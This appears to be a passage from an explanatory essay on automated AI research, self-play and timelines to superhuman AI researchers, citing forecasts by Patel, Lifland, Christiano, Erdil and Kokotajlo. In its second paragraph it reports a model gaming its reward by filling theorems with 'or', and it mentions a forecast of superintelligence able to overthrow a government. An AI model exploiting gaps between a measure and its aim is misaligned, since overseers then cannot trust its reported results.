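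Automated research is much like expert iteration. An AI suggests a change to the training method, an experiment measures the result, the company keeps the change if it helps, and the next model is better at research. Unlike expert iteration, this loop improves the training method as well as the model. It could go very fast even if self-play for language models never works well, and it could also be what makes self-play work. Evidence that one will succeed is therefore not necessarily evidence that the other will.

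The verifier problem arises here in a new form. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected to Patel that most of the work in building AI lies in turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is hard to cheat on if the test text stays secret, but it is only loosely related to being a good lawyer or a trustworthy agent. Self-training has already shown how readily models exploit gaps between a measure and its aim, as when the proposer earned high rewards by filling its theorems with "or".

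A speed-up of 1.7 fits a year's progress into about seven months, which is not itself a jump. Patel expects AI researchers to cover the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years of work, in one year, which requires a speed-up of about 6. The forecasts depend on the feedback growing stronger as the models improve. Lifland and colleagues include that feedback in their main model, which gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher when they fit it to the 1.7 figure. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave the feedback out, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

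Patel reports that Christiano, whose figures for Go made progress look steadier, now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is consistent with his 2021 argument that progress would be continuous, since continuous progress can still be very fast.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. The term means that AI researchers, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, improve AI so quickly that about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though by the end of 2027 he expects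 AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far better software can go without more hardware. Jones's Hex curves suggest how demanding such progress could be, since each further 500 Elo points takes ten times as long as the last on the same chips. A self-play loop can therefore keep improving at the same rate only if people or AIs keep finding ways to get ten times as much out of those chips.
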